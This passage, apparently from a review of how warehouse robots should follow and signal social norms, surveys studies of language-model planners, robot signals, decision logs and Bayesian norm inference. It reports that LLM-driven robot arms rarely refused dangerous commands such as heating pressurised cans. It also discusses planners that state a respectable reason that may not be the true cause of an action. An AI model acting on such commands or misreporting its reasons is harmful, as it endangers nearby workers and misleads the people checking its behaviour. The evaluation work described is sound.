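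The averages combine tasks with very different results. For giving way to a person, the task closest to warehouse work, compliance rose from 38 per cent to 90 with the category and 97 with the specific rule. For waiting in a queue, it rose from 9.3 per cent to 35.3 with the category, but fell to 32 with the specific rule. For asking for directions without interrupting a conversation, the specific rule raised compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of trials that achieved both aims fell from 56 to 42.7. A warehouse robot could likewise always obey "yield to people at blind junctions" but fail to deliver any totes, so tests of a planner's compliance should also count deliveries.

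Zhao and colleagues then kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied what they told it:

| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the goal | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The norm's category | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A cue written by a small model that had seen the scene | 50.2% | 46.0% |
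| A person's description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The database held more than 150,000 entries about what people expect in various settings, but it barely helped. A plain description, such as "several people are standing in line", worked almost as well as the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planner's main difficulty is identifying which details of a scene matter.

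This is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates it. Some of the descriptions come close to stating the norm. The one for a friend's bedroom, for example, includes the instruction to "consider whether you should enter". The researchers also didn't check whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so the retrieval software may be partly responsible. They tried these variations with only one model.

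For a warehouse, the results favour a short set of site rules over a large handbook of etiquette. They also suggest giving the planner the current facts relevant to those rules, such as that the robot is at a blind junction and that the sensor indicates somebody approaching. The site already has this information.

*NormAct* has other limits. Its scenes are synthetic and brief, with at most three rounds of planning, and the planner chooses from ready-made actions, so it never encounters problems such as sensor noise or wheel slip. Each planner attempted each scene once at each level of guidance. Another language model judged some of the answers, although it agreed with a human annotator on 238 of 240 sampled answers.

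### Newer models and physical robots

The three models in *NormAct* are already several releases old. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as the planner for a simulated household robot. One part of the benchmark is set during a Korean family's Lunar New Year and tests whether the robot follows norms it has been given explicitly. A model may already know the holiday's customs, so the researchers also examined whether this part measures obedience to the stated norms.

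The same doubt arises in a warehouse, where a model that keeps right may be following the site's rule or copying what most people do. The site can test this by telling the model to keep left in a simulation. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to do worse when they had to fulfil a request within safety constraints and household rules. All the leading models did worst in the part of the benchmark where one request affects several people, as is usually the case at a junction.

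The evidence on whether physical robots follow unstated norms is discouraging. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had six models control a pair of robot arms and gave them four dangerous instructions, with 20 trials of each. Four models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But no model refused more than once in 20 trials to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, or a lithium battery in a pot of water.

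These trials show that a site can't assume a model will apply an unstated norm, even an obvious one. The models had no written rules, so the results don't show whether a rule such as "never heat a pressurised container" would have stopped them. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which a GPT-6 Astra planner made several unsafe movements and damaged the hardware. Their software has "guards" that can alter or reject any command from the model before it reaches the arms.

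The physical tests of written norms used simpler setups. *NORM-Nav* used a language model only to translate instructions, and the ARI humanoid followed a single rule in a demonstration. None of these studies had one of the newest models plan a physical robot's route among people from a set of written norms. A site planning to do this should expect to run its own trials.

### Matching the route to the norm

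The best way to enforce a norm depends on how much people rely on it and how quickly the situation can change. Pickers choose a side of the aisle before they see the robot, so the planner should follow the passing rule strictly. The engineers could close the left lane in the costmap and reopen it only when something blocks the right. The robot would waste some time crossing the aisle between totes, but a picker at a blind corner would know which side it was on.

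The junction rule needs runtime enforcement, since a picker can appear after the robot has made its plan. The rule is also worth verifying, because it depends on a sensor, a message and the brakes working in sequence, and a small delay matters. The engineers should repeat the verification whenever an update changes how the robot orders its tasks.

Weights are most useful when the robot must break some norm and nobody has much reason to expect one choice over another. For example, a weighted planner is well suited to deciding whether the robot should be late or wait briefly in an empty aisle. But a packer in an occupied bay needs to know in advance whether the robot will drive through, so that decision should not be left to weights.

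A learned planner is best at situations that nobody thought to list, such as a burst carton or a group of trainees standing in the cross-aisle, and it can help with these without having complete control. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a conventional planner proposes several collision-free paths, and a model trained on social situations chooses the most considerate one. In four kinds of encounter, the robot spent less time in people's personal space than the alternatives tested. The system has no stated rules that could be posted on a notice, but a site could add a step that deletes every path that breaks a written norm before the model chooses. The model could then still choose a path that keeps well clear of the trainees, but not one that breaks a norm of keeping right.

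## Telling people which norm applies, and accounting for exceptions

A robot that never leaves the right-hand lane can still startle a picker who doesn't know the keep-right norm, so someone has to tell people which norms the robot follows. Site managers can do much of this before anyone meets the robot. The robot also has to signal during the encounter, and someone may have to explain any odd behaviour afterwards.

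### Notices, briefings and paint

The warehouse's existing three-line notice works for people who walk past it, have time to stop and can read its language. A visiting driver who comes in through the loading door may not pass it, have time to stop or know the language, and an agency worker who starts mid-shift may miss the briefing as well. Arrows painted in each lane reach both of them and need no translation. But a loaded trolley hides the floor from the person pushing it, pallets end up on top of the arrows, and someone with poor sight may see neither the arrows nor the notice. Escorting a driver who visits once a month probably costs less than teaching them the norms.

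Teaching people a norm in training doesn't ensure that they follow it. *But where are you going?* describes a shift that one of the researchers worked moving carts in an Amazon warehouse, with no robots present. Workers there were trained to use their voices and hand signals at intersections, but they rarely did. They used context to work out where others were heading. For example, they knew that full pallet jacks usually go towards the outbound docks. They also had very little preference for passing on the right, because they passed wherever poles and pallets left room.

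Pickers in a building like that could not tell from how their colleagues move which side a robot will pass on. The briefing should therefore present "robots keep right" as a fact about the robots, and let new staff practise walking past one a few times before they do it with a full trolley.

Amazon's workers particularly wanted training when a robot's purpose or behaviour changed. They were also uncomfortable when they didn't know what all of its signals meant, so staff need to be taught every light or sound that engineers add. If a software update makes any line of the notice untrue, the site should correct the notice and brief the staff before the robots run it.

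### Signalling a movement and signalling a norm

A robot can signal where it will be in the next second or two ("turning left") or how it will respond to a picker ("I am giving way", meaning that it will stay where it is if the picker crosses). The second kind of signal is most useful when the robot is standing still, because the picker then has no movement to interpret.

Most research on robot signals concerns movements. An exception is *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays* (Ibrahim, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot arm with a strip of lights shared a table with a person assembling blocks. A green light meant that the arm would stop if the person's hand was in its path, and a red light meant that it would carry on. The arm set the colour before each movement and kept it until the movement ended. Participants read what the colours meant and did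 a practice round beforehand.

The researchers then added an animated face, which looked watchful in green mode and angry in red mode. The 18 participants found the robot more interactive with the face, but it did not significantly improve their ability to anticipate collisions, the clarity of the robot's intent or the speed of the work. A face apparently adds little once people know a simple code. The experiment can't show how much the lights helped, because every condition included them.

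Ibrahim and colleagues excluded nine participants because of malfunctions, such as the lights or the tablet failing. A warehouse will have such failures too, so the norm signal should be a light that comes on when the robot yields. Staff should learn to assume nothing about what an unlit robot will do.

Colour alone is a poor signal. People with the most common kinds of colour blindness have trouble telling red from green, and green has no settled meaning on a robot. On Ibrahim and colleagues' arm, green meant that the robot would stop for a person, while Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos (2021), in *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?*, used green arrows to show where a robot was about to drive. *Human-Robot Communication*, a review of light signals, found that designers use the same combinations of light features for different robot states, and suggested standardising them. Until that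 happens, a site with robots from several manufacturers should choose one yielding signal for all of them and make it recognisable by its pattern, such as a slow pulse.

### How well each channel works

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several communication channels on the four-legged robot Spot. They made 78 short videos of it at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone and starting to move. Each of 210 people watched ten videos online and predicted what the robot would do next, choosing from six options.

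| Channel | What the robot did | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moved without a signal | 14% |
| Body language | Leaned or pointed a limb towards its route; bowed, crouched or sat to yield | 44% |
| Lights | Lit one side for a turn, or showed a yielding light | 58% |
| Speech | Spoke a phrase such as "turning left" | 82% |
| Text | Displayed the same phrase | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance, which was about 17 per cent, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. With body language they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. A site therefore can't judge a signal by asking staff whether they feel sure what the robot will do.

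The high scores for text and speech are less impressive than they look. When the display reads "turning left" and one of the answers is "turn left", the task is close to a reading test. The videos also showed an enlarged display and lasted almost ten seconds on average, whereas a picker who meets the robot 2 metres away at a blind junction has about one second. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may make explicit signals look more effective than they are, and that noise, language and viewing angle would cause problems in practice.

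Combining channels raised people's confidence slightly but did not make their predictions more accurate than the best explicit channels alone. People were less confident when channels contradicted each other than when they agreed, but no less confident than when there was no signal. They may therefore act on a contradictory signal without much hesitation. For example, a picker may trust the warehouse robot's yielding light even while the robot creeps forward.

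At a workbench, a signal's position matters as well as its type. In *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues (2021) had people sort coloured blocks at a table with Baxter, a two-armed robot. Before moving an arm, Baxter showed which one it would move by using a light or a small movement of its head, forearm or gripper. For a control group, it only paused. The 84 participants were split into seven groups of 12.

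People found a ring of lights near the gripper the most noticeable and least confusing signal, but the differences were not statistically significant, and groups of 12 were too small to detect any but large ones. The researchers plausibly suggest that a light looks different from the robot's ordinary work, whereas a small arm movement meant as a signal can pass for part of the job. Ibrahim and colleagues also found in pilot trials that a face mounted at human height was outside people's main field of view while they worked, so they moved it down to the table.

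In a warehouse, a trolley can hide a robot from view. Amazon's Proteus lifts carts from below and is only 20 centimetres tall, so a load can easily hide a light on its body. A projector can put the signal on the floor instead. Hetherington and colleagues showed 229 people videos of a robot that either projected arrows or flashed orange lights like a car's indicators. When the robot went straight ahead, people found the arrows more acceptable than the lights, which mostly stayed off and so gave them little information. When it turned, the arrows had a clear advantage only if they showed the robot's immediate path.

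The robot in those videos paused for five seconds at the junction so that viewers had time to understand the signal. It sometimes began to turn before the signal changed, and the lights sometimes flashed unexpectedly because the robot's planned path kept changing. Such faults would be especially harmful in a signal about a norm. Projected arrows also fade in sunlight and disappear behind obstacles.

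Better signals can save time as well as improve ratings. *What Is the Robot Thinking?* compared a screen, lights on a robot arm and a floor display in a simulated manufacturing task, and found that feedback cut the robot's average blocked time by at least 12 per cent.

### What people notice about a moving robot

Amazon asked 16 workers to think aloud around a robot that used lights as turn signals. The workers talked most about the lights, but the researchers had asked about those. After the lights, they commented most on the robot's motion, twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature. Some recognised the lights as indicators. Others didn't, and one suggested fitting "a real turn signal".

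In a later session, workers acted out encounters with Proteus. They wanted robots to keep off-centre in the aisles, so that anyone could see which side to pass on, and to carry a sign showing their destination. They also wanted a signal that a robot had noticed them, such as a brief stop. None proposed the exaggerated early turns that robotics researchers use to show where a robot is heading. Amazon had not yet tested the workers' suggestions on robots, and people sometimes dislike features they asked for once they try them.

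When a robot keeps to one side, people can't always tell that it will stay there. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot, controlled by a hidden person, in a corridor. They generally rated it worst when it stopped in front of them. But some were also anxious when it stayed at the side and kept going, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. A robot that follows a keep-right norm looks the same. The notice gives staff a reason to expect the robot to stay on its side, which these participants didn't get from its motion alone.

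At blind corners, a robot's motion and lights don't help until the robot comes into view. Amazon's workers suggested a beacon at the end of an aisle to warn that a robot was about to come out, and some wanted robots to make a sound there. The warehouse could fix a lamp to the racking and connect it to the robots' software. It should use sound more sparingly, because if 20 robots each beeped on 300 trips in an eight-hour shift, somebody would hear a beep about every five seconds, and pickers would soon ignore them. The robots could beep only when the junction sensor detects someone approaching.

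Even then, some people won't hear a beep. LeMasurier and colleagues left sound out of their study because factories are often too noisy for it. Four of their 84 participants reported a hearing deficiency and two a colour vision deficiency. At the same rates, a workforce of 200 would include about ten people with a hearing deficiency and five with a colour vision deficiency. It is therefore worthwhile to use both a lamp and a beep at the corner, even though Cohen and colleagues found that extra channels added little for people who could perceive them all.

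### Backing off, stepping forward and asking people to move

When a robot yields by standing still, its intent is ambiguous. *Back-off* (2021) tested having the robot reverse a little to show that the other party may go first. In a video study with 167 people, this was the most legible of four motions. *You Are In My Way* reports that almost twice as many people recognised yielding when the robot backed up as when it stopped and waited.

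The researchers then had 78 people meet a real robot at a bottleneck. By the second encounter, people walked more efficiently when the robot backed up slightly than when it just stopped. By the third, they lost only a little time whichever it did. Regular staff may therefore learn to read a plain stop within a few encounters. The backward movement helps visitors and new starters most, who are also the least likely to have seen the notice.

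NAVER LABS Europe developed a similar gesture for its robots at lifts, a slow backward movement with pulsing blue lights. To claim priority, the robot instead moves slowly forward with an alert sound and a directional blue light. Most participants understood both gestures, and they considered the backward one polite. The forward one made the interaction faster but seemed more aggressive, and people thought only urgency could justify it. NAVER avoided speech, partly because it leads people to overestimate what a robot can understand.

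The warehouse robot doesn't need the forward gesture at blind junctions, because its norm there is to yield. Including the gesture anyway would tempt somebody to use it when orders are late. For the backward gesture, the robot should reverse slowly, over a short distance, and only after checking that the space is clear. Amazon's workers were generally comfortable around robots unless they expected one to stop or reverse quickly, and a robot in an aisle may have a picker behind it.

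Sometimes a robot can't proceed until somebody moves. NAVER designed a three-step request for these cases that starts with soft beeps and subtle lights and escalates to clearer motions and short messages on a screen. *Investigating Robot Behaviors to Resolve Navigation Blocks*, the paper on the experiment, reports that people were easier to engage when they were the obstacle than when an object belonging to someone else was in the way. Sound combined with text worked best for getting attention and conveying the robot's request, and adding motion had little effect.

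A picker will probably step aside for a robot but may reasonably ignore its request to shift a pallet, which could be heavy or somebody else's responsibility. If a pallet blocks both lanes, the robot should message the supervisor, and it should stop asking as soon as the way is clear. NAVER found that people expect each step of such an exchange to come at the right time, and a robot with limited sensing can easily get the timing wrong.

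### Pauses that people take for messages

NAVER's participants read meaning into everything the robot did, including movements it made only to re-localise (work out its own position again). These movements may include small turns that have nothing to do with anyone nearby. People in the lift studies misread safety pauses in the same way.

People can infer too much about a robot's abilities as well as its intentions. One Amazon worker watched a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. The worker had no information about whether the robot could detect people.

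Engineers can prevent some of these misunderstandings by having the robot do its maintenance movements elsewhere. The transport robot can usually re-localise in its waiting bay, where nobody is waiting to see what it will do. It can't avoid protective stops, but it can mark them with a different light from the one it uses for yielding. If a picker starts to cross during an accidental pause, the robot should stay put until they have finished. This delays the robot by a few seconds, but it keeps the picker from discovering halfway across that the robot wasn't yielding.

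A yielding light is informative only if the robot rarely shows it for any other reason. Suppose a robot stops at a junction 100 times, 60 times to give way and 40 times for other reasons. If the light comes on at every stop, a picker who crosses on seeing it will still be right only 60 per cent of the time. If it comes on for 57 of the stops to give way and 2 of the others, the picker will be right 57 times in 59, or about 97 per cent of the time.

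The warehouse's mouth rule fails this test. It requires the robot to enter the junction within 3 seconds of reaching the aisle mouth, or else switch on its yielding light. If a pallet truck is blocking the junction, the light will come on even though the robot isn't yielding to anyone. The light can also come on too late. A picker who comes within 5 metres of the junction one second after the robot reaches the mouth, walking at 1.6 metres per second, will be less than 2 metres from the junction when the light comes on. The team should instead keep the light on whenever the junction rule is keeping the robot out. The mouth rule can then have a separate "blocked" light as its fallback.

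### Answering "why did you do that?"

Signals are too brief to explain an exception. Someone the robot delayed may later want to know why. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes software that answers such questions from the robot's own rules.

The rules use a temporal logic that can refer to objects, so the software can count the objects for which a robot has broken a rule. Each rule also has a weight and a priority. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority by weight, but no amount of compliance with lower-priority rules justifies breaking a higher-priority one. Kasenberg and Scheutz had suggested this strict ranking a year earlier for future work.

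The example is a shopping robot that should bring home a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. A higher-priority rule forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't bought. When someone asks why the robot did something, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the robot really did it. If a user asks why the robot bought nothing, the answer is that it bought the glasses.
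2. It checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. The robot couldn't have bought both items, so if asked why it didn't, the software replies that this was impossible.
3. If there was an alternative, it constructs one and compares the violation costs of the two courses of action.
4. It reports either that the alternative would have been just as good or that it "would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask which rules and what the robot would have done.

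The same method can deal with a stop in the aisle mouth. Suppose the robot reaches the mouth when the cross-aisle is empty, and a picker approaches the junction one second later. The robot stays in the mouth until 6 seconds have passed, and a second picker, stuck behind it, asks why it didn't leave within 3 seconds. If the site ranks the junction rule above the mouth rule, the answer could be:

> "I could have left the aisle mouth within 3 seconds, but only by entering a blind junction while a person was approaching, which would have broken a more important rule."

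The second picker might then ask why the robot hadn't stayed in its waiting bay. In hindsight it should have, because one more second there would have let it detect the first picker coming and avoid breaking either rule. Kasenberg and colleagues' software can't give this answer because it assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that the robot acted optimally, which rules out a better alternative. The right reply is that nobody was approaching when the robot left the bay, but the software can give that reply only if it has a record of what the sensor reported at that moment.

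Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 people recruited online, who read transcripts of conversations with the shopping robot. Some saw the full explanations. Others saw a vague version that mentioned rules that were more important, without naming them, or a version that inserted barely translated logic into the sentences. The full explanations scored higher than the other two versions on clarity and on how well people felt they understood the robot's decisions. People trusted the robot significantly more with the full explanations than with the logical version, but the difference from the vague version fell just short of significance. The study did not measure whether people could predict the robot's next decision.

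These explanations can also reveal changes that staff would otherwise miss. In the earlier example, a manager raised the weight for lateness, and the robot began cutting through an occupied packing bay. A packer who asked why would learn that the robot now treats arriving late as worse than crossing the bay, and could raise it with the manager the same day.

### Catching a violation and putting it right

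*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch norm violations before they happen, for robots that receive spoken or written instructions. People often base instructions on false assumptions, such as that the robot can enter a room when there is a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door. A language model lists the assumptions behind the instruction and the evidence that would confirm them. The robot gathers that evidence from its sensors, connected devices or site policies, and the model revises its list. If following the instruction would break a norm, the robot asks for permission. If the violation would be serious, it instead refuses, explains why and suggests an alternative.

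The researchers ran ten scenes five times each and compared the results with the judgements of three human annotators. The full system identified the right kind of problem in 88 per cent of trials and chose the right repair in 84 per cent. The language model alone scored 46 and 44 per cent. That model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is old by 2026 standards, so the checking might help less with a newer one.

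The system did much worse when people disagreed. It responded as expected in 6 of 10 trials where two people wanted different things, such as a parent and child arguing over the television, compared with 38 of 40 trials of the other scenes. Most of its failures involved hidden facts, norms or conflicts between people, where it sometimes offered a "plausible but incomplete" repair. A warehouse junction often involves two people with different interests, so the site should decide in advance who has priority rather than leave the robot to negotiate it.

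If the robot has broken a norm, it should first stop making things worse, for example by clearing the aisle mouth, and then it can acknowledge the mistake. Zhang and colleagues review earlier experiments in which an apology that accepted responsibility restored trust better than a denial. Apologies, explanations and promises all lost their effect as violations accumulated, and a broken promise damaged trust more than simpler repairs did. The robot therefore shouldn't promise not to repeat the violation. Only the people who maintain its rules can make that promise, and they should wait until they have found and fixed the cause.

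### What the log should contain

To find the cause, the team has to know which norm was active at the time. A video of the robot standing in the aisle mouth doesn't show whether it was yielding, blocked or broken. The log for that stop might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions of the rules, rankings and weights | Rule set 12; junction rule ranked above mouth rule |
| Facts the rules used, and where they came from | Junction sensor: nobody at 0 seconds, person within 5 metres at 1 second |
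| Rules triggered, with exceptions and fallbacks | Mouth rule at 0 seconds; junction rule at 1 second; mouth fallback at 3 seconds |
| Alternatives the planner rejected, and why | Enter the junction at 2 seconds: breaks the junction rule |
| What the robot did, and which part of the software decided | Held position until 6 seconds; command from the rule enforcer, no protective stop |
| Signals shown | Yielding light on from 1 to 6 seconds |

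The version numbers matter because staff may ask about an incident after somebody has changed the rules. Without them, the software might explain what the robot did on Monday using weights set on Thursday. The log should also record what the robot perceived, even if it later turns out to be wrong. If the sensor missed a picker, the robot may have followed its norm correctly on false information, and the team needs to repair the sensor rather than change the rule.

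Logs that record only completed actions leave out the events people are most likely to ask about. In Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, the robot logs the time, the step and its view of the world after each action. But when it detects a problem, it passes control to the repair routine without adding an entry. An engineer who copied the algorithm exactly would have a good record only of trips without problems. The site should also log every refusal, wait and exception.

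European law requires some robots to keep data on safety decisions, but site operators who want to know why a robot changed lanes will have to ask the supplier for that record. The log can include "person approaching" without identifying the person. Otherwise, pickers may suspect, with some reason, that the system is also used to time their breaks.

### Explanations that sound right but are wrong

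An explanation can cite a real norm and true facts and still give the wrong cause. Suppose the robot in the aisle mouth stopped because a wheel motor failed, just as the picker came within 5 metres. Software that compares courses of action would still give the same explanation as before, that entering the junction would have broken a more important rule. The second picker would accept this explanation, and nobody would check the motor.

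Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot computed the best plan under its rules and carried it out. A real robot may also stop because of a fault or a protective stop. The explanation software should therefore check which part of the system issued the stop command before it looks for a norm. If the motor controller issued it, the explanation should be that the motor failed.

Learned planners make the problem harder because there may be no explicit comparison of rules to report. If someone asks a language model why it moved the robot to the right, the model can answer "because site rules require robots to keep right". That might be the cause, but the model may instead have copied what most people do and then given the most respectable reason for it. Zhang and colleagues' system discards any proposed problem that the evidence doesn't support, which makes the facts in an explanation more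 reliable. However, their evaluation measured agreement with human annotators and did not test whether the stated reason had caused the action.

A site can test whether a robot's stated reason for an action is accurate by replaying logged situations in simulation with that reason removed. If the stated reason for a stop is an approaching picker, engineers can delete the picker and run the same scene again. Learned planners don't always act the same way in the same scene, so each version needs many runs. If the robot stops in 19 of 20 runs with the picker and 18 of 20 without, the picker made little difference, and the explanation is wrong or at best incomplete. If it stops in 19 runs with the picker and 1 without, the explanation is probably sound for that scene.

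Such tests are too slow for answering a picker's question during a shift. It is safer to have the rule-checking software explain whatever it controls. If it removed every path in the left-hand lane before the learned planner chose a route, it can correctly report that a norm ruled those paths out. But it can't explain why the planner then chose to pass 90 centimetres from a trolley instead of 70. For choices like that, the best available answer may be that both paths were allowed and no norm favoured either.

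## How people infer a robot's norms from what it does

Most pickers will watch the robot rather than ask it why it did something. Within a few shifts, they will have firm ideas about how it behaves at junctions, whether or not anyone has briefed them. Some of those ideas will be wrong, so site managers need to know what people conclude from the behaviour they see.

### A rule that fits every trip

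Someone who watches a robot's hand to see which bottle it will pick up is inferring a goal. The inference concerns one movement and has no further use once the hand arrives. Someone who infers a norm asks which standing rule would make a whole series of actions likely, across different jobs and perhaps different robots. Bayes' rule covers both cases, but for a norm the observer multiplies together the evidence from every occasion:

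P(norm | actions) ∝ P(norm) × P(action 1 | norm) × P(action 2 | norm) × …

If an empty transport robot waits at a blind junction while a picker crosses, it may have a norm of yielding, or an engineer may have told it to wait there for its next order. If it waits again with a full tote, and then a second robot on a different job also waits, any explanation based on one job becomes less likely. Ten waits by the same robot on the same errand would be less convincing, because the same cause may explain them all, and multiplying the probabilities of the waits assumes that they are independent.

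Observers can also infer which norm a robot prioritizes when two conflict. A robot that stops in the aisle mouth to let a picker cross breaks one of the warehouse's norms to keep another, and anyone who knows both norms can see which one it prioritized. Kasenberg and Scheutz automate this kind of inference in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*.

### Five yields and a failure

Suppose a new picker thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the robots have a norm of yielding at blind junctions. A robot with the norm yields 95 per cent of the time, since sensors sometimes fail. A robot without it yields half the time, because it happens to arrive second or stops for some other reason. After the picker has seen one yield:

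P(norm | yield) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.59 ≈ 0.32

The rest is easier to calculate using odds. The picker starts with odds of 1 to 4. Each yield multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each failure to yield multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

| What the picker has to go on | Belief in the norm | Chance the robot yields next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.59 |
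| One yield | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Five yields | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Five yields, then one unexplained failure | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| An announcement believed at 0.9, nothing seen yet | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The last column averages over the two possibilities. After five yields, for example, it is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89. An announcement gives a slightly higher figure without the five encounters, provided the picker believes it. But one unexplained failure to yield would still cut the picker's belief in the norm from 0.90 to 0.47.

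A failure lowers the picker's belief so much because a robot with the norm should rarely fail to yield. After the failure in the table, the picker needs to see the robot yield four more times before the belief is back above 0.86.

A failure lowers the picker's belief that the robot has the norm by less if the picker knows of an exception that might explain it. Suppose the notice adds that a robot already crossing the junction will carry on. A robot would do that with or without the norm, so if the picker sees that it was already crossing, the belief stays at 0.86. If the picker can't tell, but thinks robots are already crossing in 30 per cent of encounters, the probability of a failure is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 with the norm and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 without it. The belief then falls to 0.76 instead of 0.38.

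The exception allows the picker to keep believing in the norm, but it does not help them predict the robot. Because robots already cross three times in ten, even a picker who has seen the robot yield five times should expect it to wait in only about 62 per cent of encounters. An exception that people can never check is worse, because it could excuse any failure. Exceptions should therefore depend on things the picker can see.

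### How people judge other people

People's judgements can follow the pattern of Bayesian inference even if they don't work from explicit probabilities. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested this with 200 people online and two short illustrated scenes. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table after a meal, and a bystander either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and a bystander may object.

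Some participants estimated the ingredients, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if a norm existed. Others judged how likely the norm was, and what each person wanted, in the light of what the people in the scene did. The researchers put the first group's estimates into five models and compared the results with the second group's average judgements:

| What the model assumes | Correlation, tray scene | Correlation, littering scene |
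|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions (the full model) | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray scene, the model that ignores norms did as well as the full model, so that scene is weak evidence that people were reasoning about a norm. The littering scene distinguishes the models better, perhaps because a prohibition often stops people from doing what they want. Tan and Ong prefer the full model, partly because participants said directly that a norm would change both what people want and what they do.

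High correlations are also easier to get than they may seem, because each covers only four kinds of judgement and a model's predictions can correlate well with people's answers while being consistently too high. Many participants were sure that the norm existed before they saw anyone act, so good behaviour could do little to increase their confidence.

How people's confidence in the norm changed is more useful to a site than the choice of model. People became less sure of the norm when someone broke it and more sure again when a bystander objected, combining evidence from both people. In the warehouse, a supervisor who takes a robot out of service after it cuts in front of somebody has the same role as the bystander. If technicians quietly repair the robot overnight, the pickers who saw the failure learn only that robots sometimes don't yield.

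### How far this applies to robots

Tan and Ong's participants judged people. They might reason differently about a robot, for instance by attributing its regular behaviour to a programmed route. Few experiments, if any, have asked people to infer a robot's norm from its movements.

The closest study may be *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019). In this online study, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets. Half thought the drone was choosing for itself, and the rest thought another player was controlling it. The drone was either skilled or unskilled, and either cautious or inclined to take risks.

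After five rounds of searching and some further tasks, participants in the robot group picked the right combination out of four between 52.5 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the drone. They also applied their view of the drone's attitude to risk to a new job. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings changed by 0.16 on average between searching and fire-fighting, which both involved a choice about risk. The change was 0.22 between searching and mapping, where both mapping options were equally risky.

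This is encouraging, because a picker has to make the same kind of inference when a robot that yielded while carrying totes is carrying something else. But a norm is held by a group that insists its members follow it, unlike one drone's preference for risk. The participants also read the odds on a screen and didn't have to push a trolley at the same time.

An experiment on how people infer robots' norms would benefit from using an arbitrary norm. A picker who predicts that robots will yield may have learned this from the robots' behavior or may simply expect good manners. *Reading the Room* (2026) addresses this problem by testing language models on 48 made-up norms that were unlikely to appear in their training data. A model that follows one of these norms most likely learned it from the community in the test.

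### What software gets wrong when it learns by watching

Inferring norms is much easier if the learner assumes that everyone around it is following the same rules. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents on this assumption in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. The agents gather apples beside a river that gets dirtier unless somebody cleans it. A learner watches three experienced agents and updates its belief in each of 68 possible norms. It treats the experienced agents as if they know the norms for certain, so it never has to work out what each one believes about the rules.

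The experienced agents followed five norms, and the learner acquired most of them within 300 steps. Earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. The learner's mistakes are at least as interesting to robot designers, because a picker could plausibly make them too.

One norm required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers often failed because they had to chase the cleaner, so the learner ended up only 0.4 confident that the norm existed. Similarly, if a warehouse robot must clear the aisle mouth within 3 seconds but often can't, it would look to observers as if it had no such norm. It would be better to give the robot a duty it can reliably carry out.

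The learner also inferred norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the five real norms, but these made up only about a third of the norms it had accepted. In one case it inferred that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. The agents kept the river clean, so it had no observations of anyone moving in those conditions. Similarly, a picker who never sees a robot in the northern cross-aisle could conclude that robots aren't allowed there, when the real reason is that none has had an order there. A notice can prevent some of these errors by telling people what robots may do as well as what they must do.

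When the researchers replaced old agents with new ones over several generations, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties that applied to just one role died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from, and agents sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through because they kept changing which norms they were trying out. Staff turnover could have a similar effect on norms that people rarely see in action. New pickers will see robots keep right on their first day but may wait weeks to see one deal with a blocked lane, so the notice is more important for the blocked-lane rule.

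### What low-stakes rules reveal

A rule can be informative even if it has little practical effect. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, although it may mean a great deal to the group. Among the Awá people of Brazil, for example, men put only dark feathers on their arrows. One man uses bright feathers and makes his arrows far too long, and the others mock him. Anyone who sees this learns that the group punishes people who break its rules.

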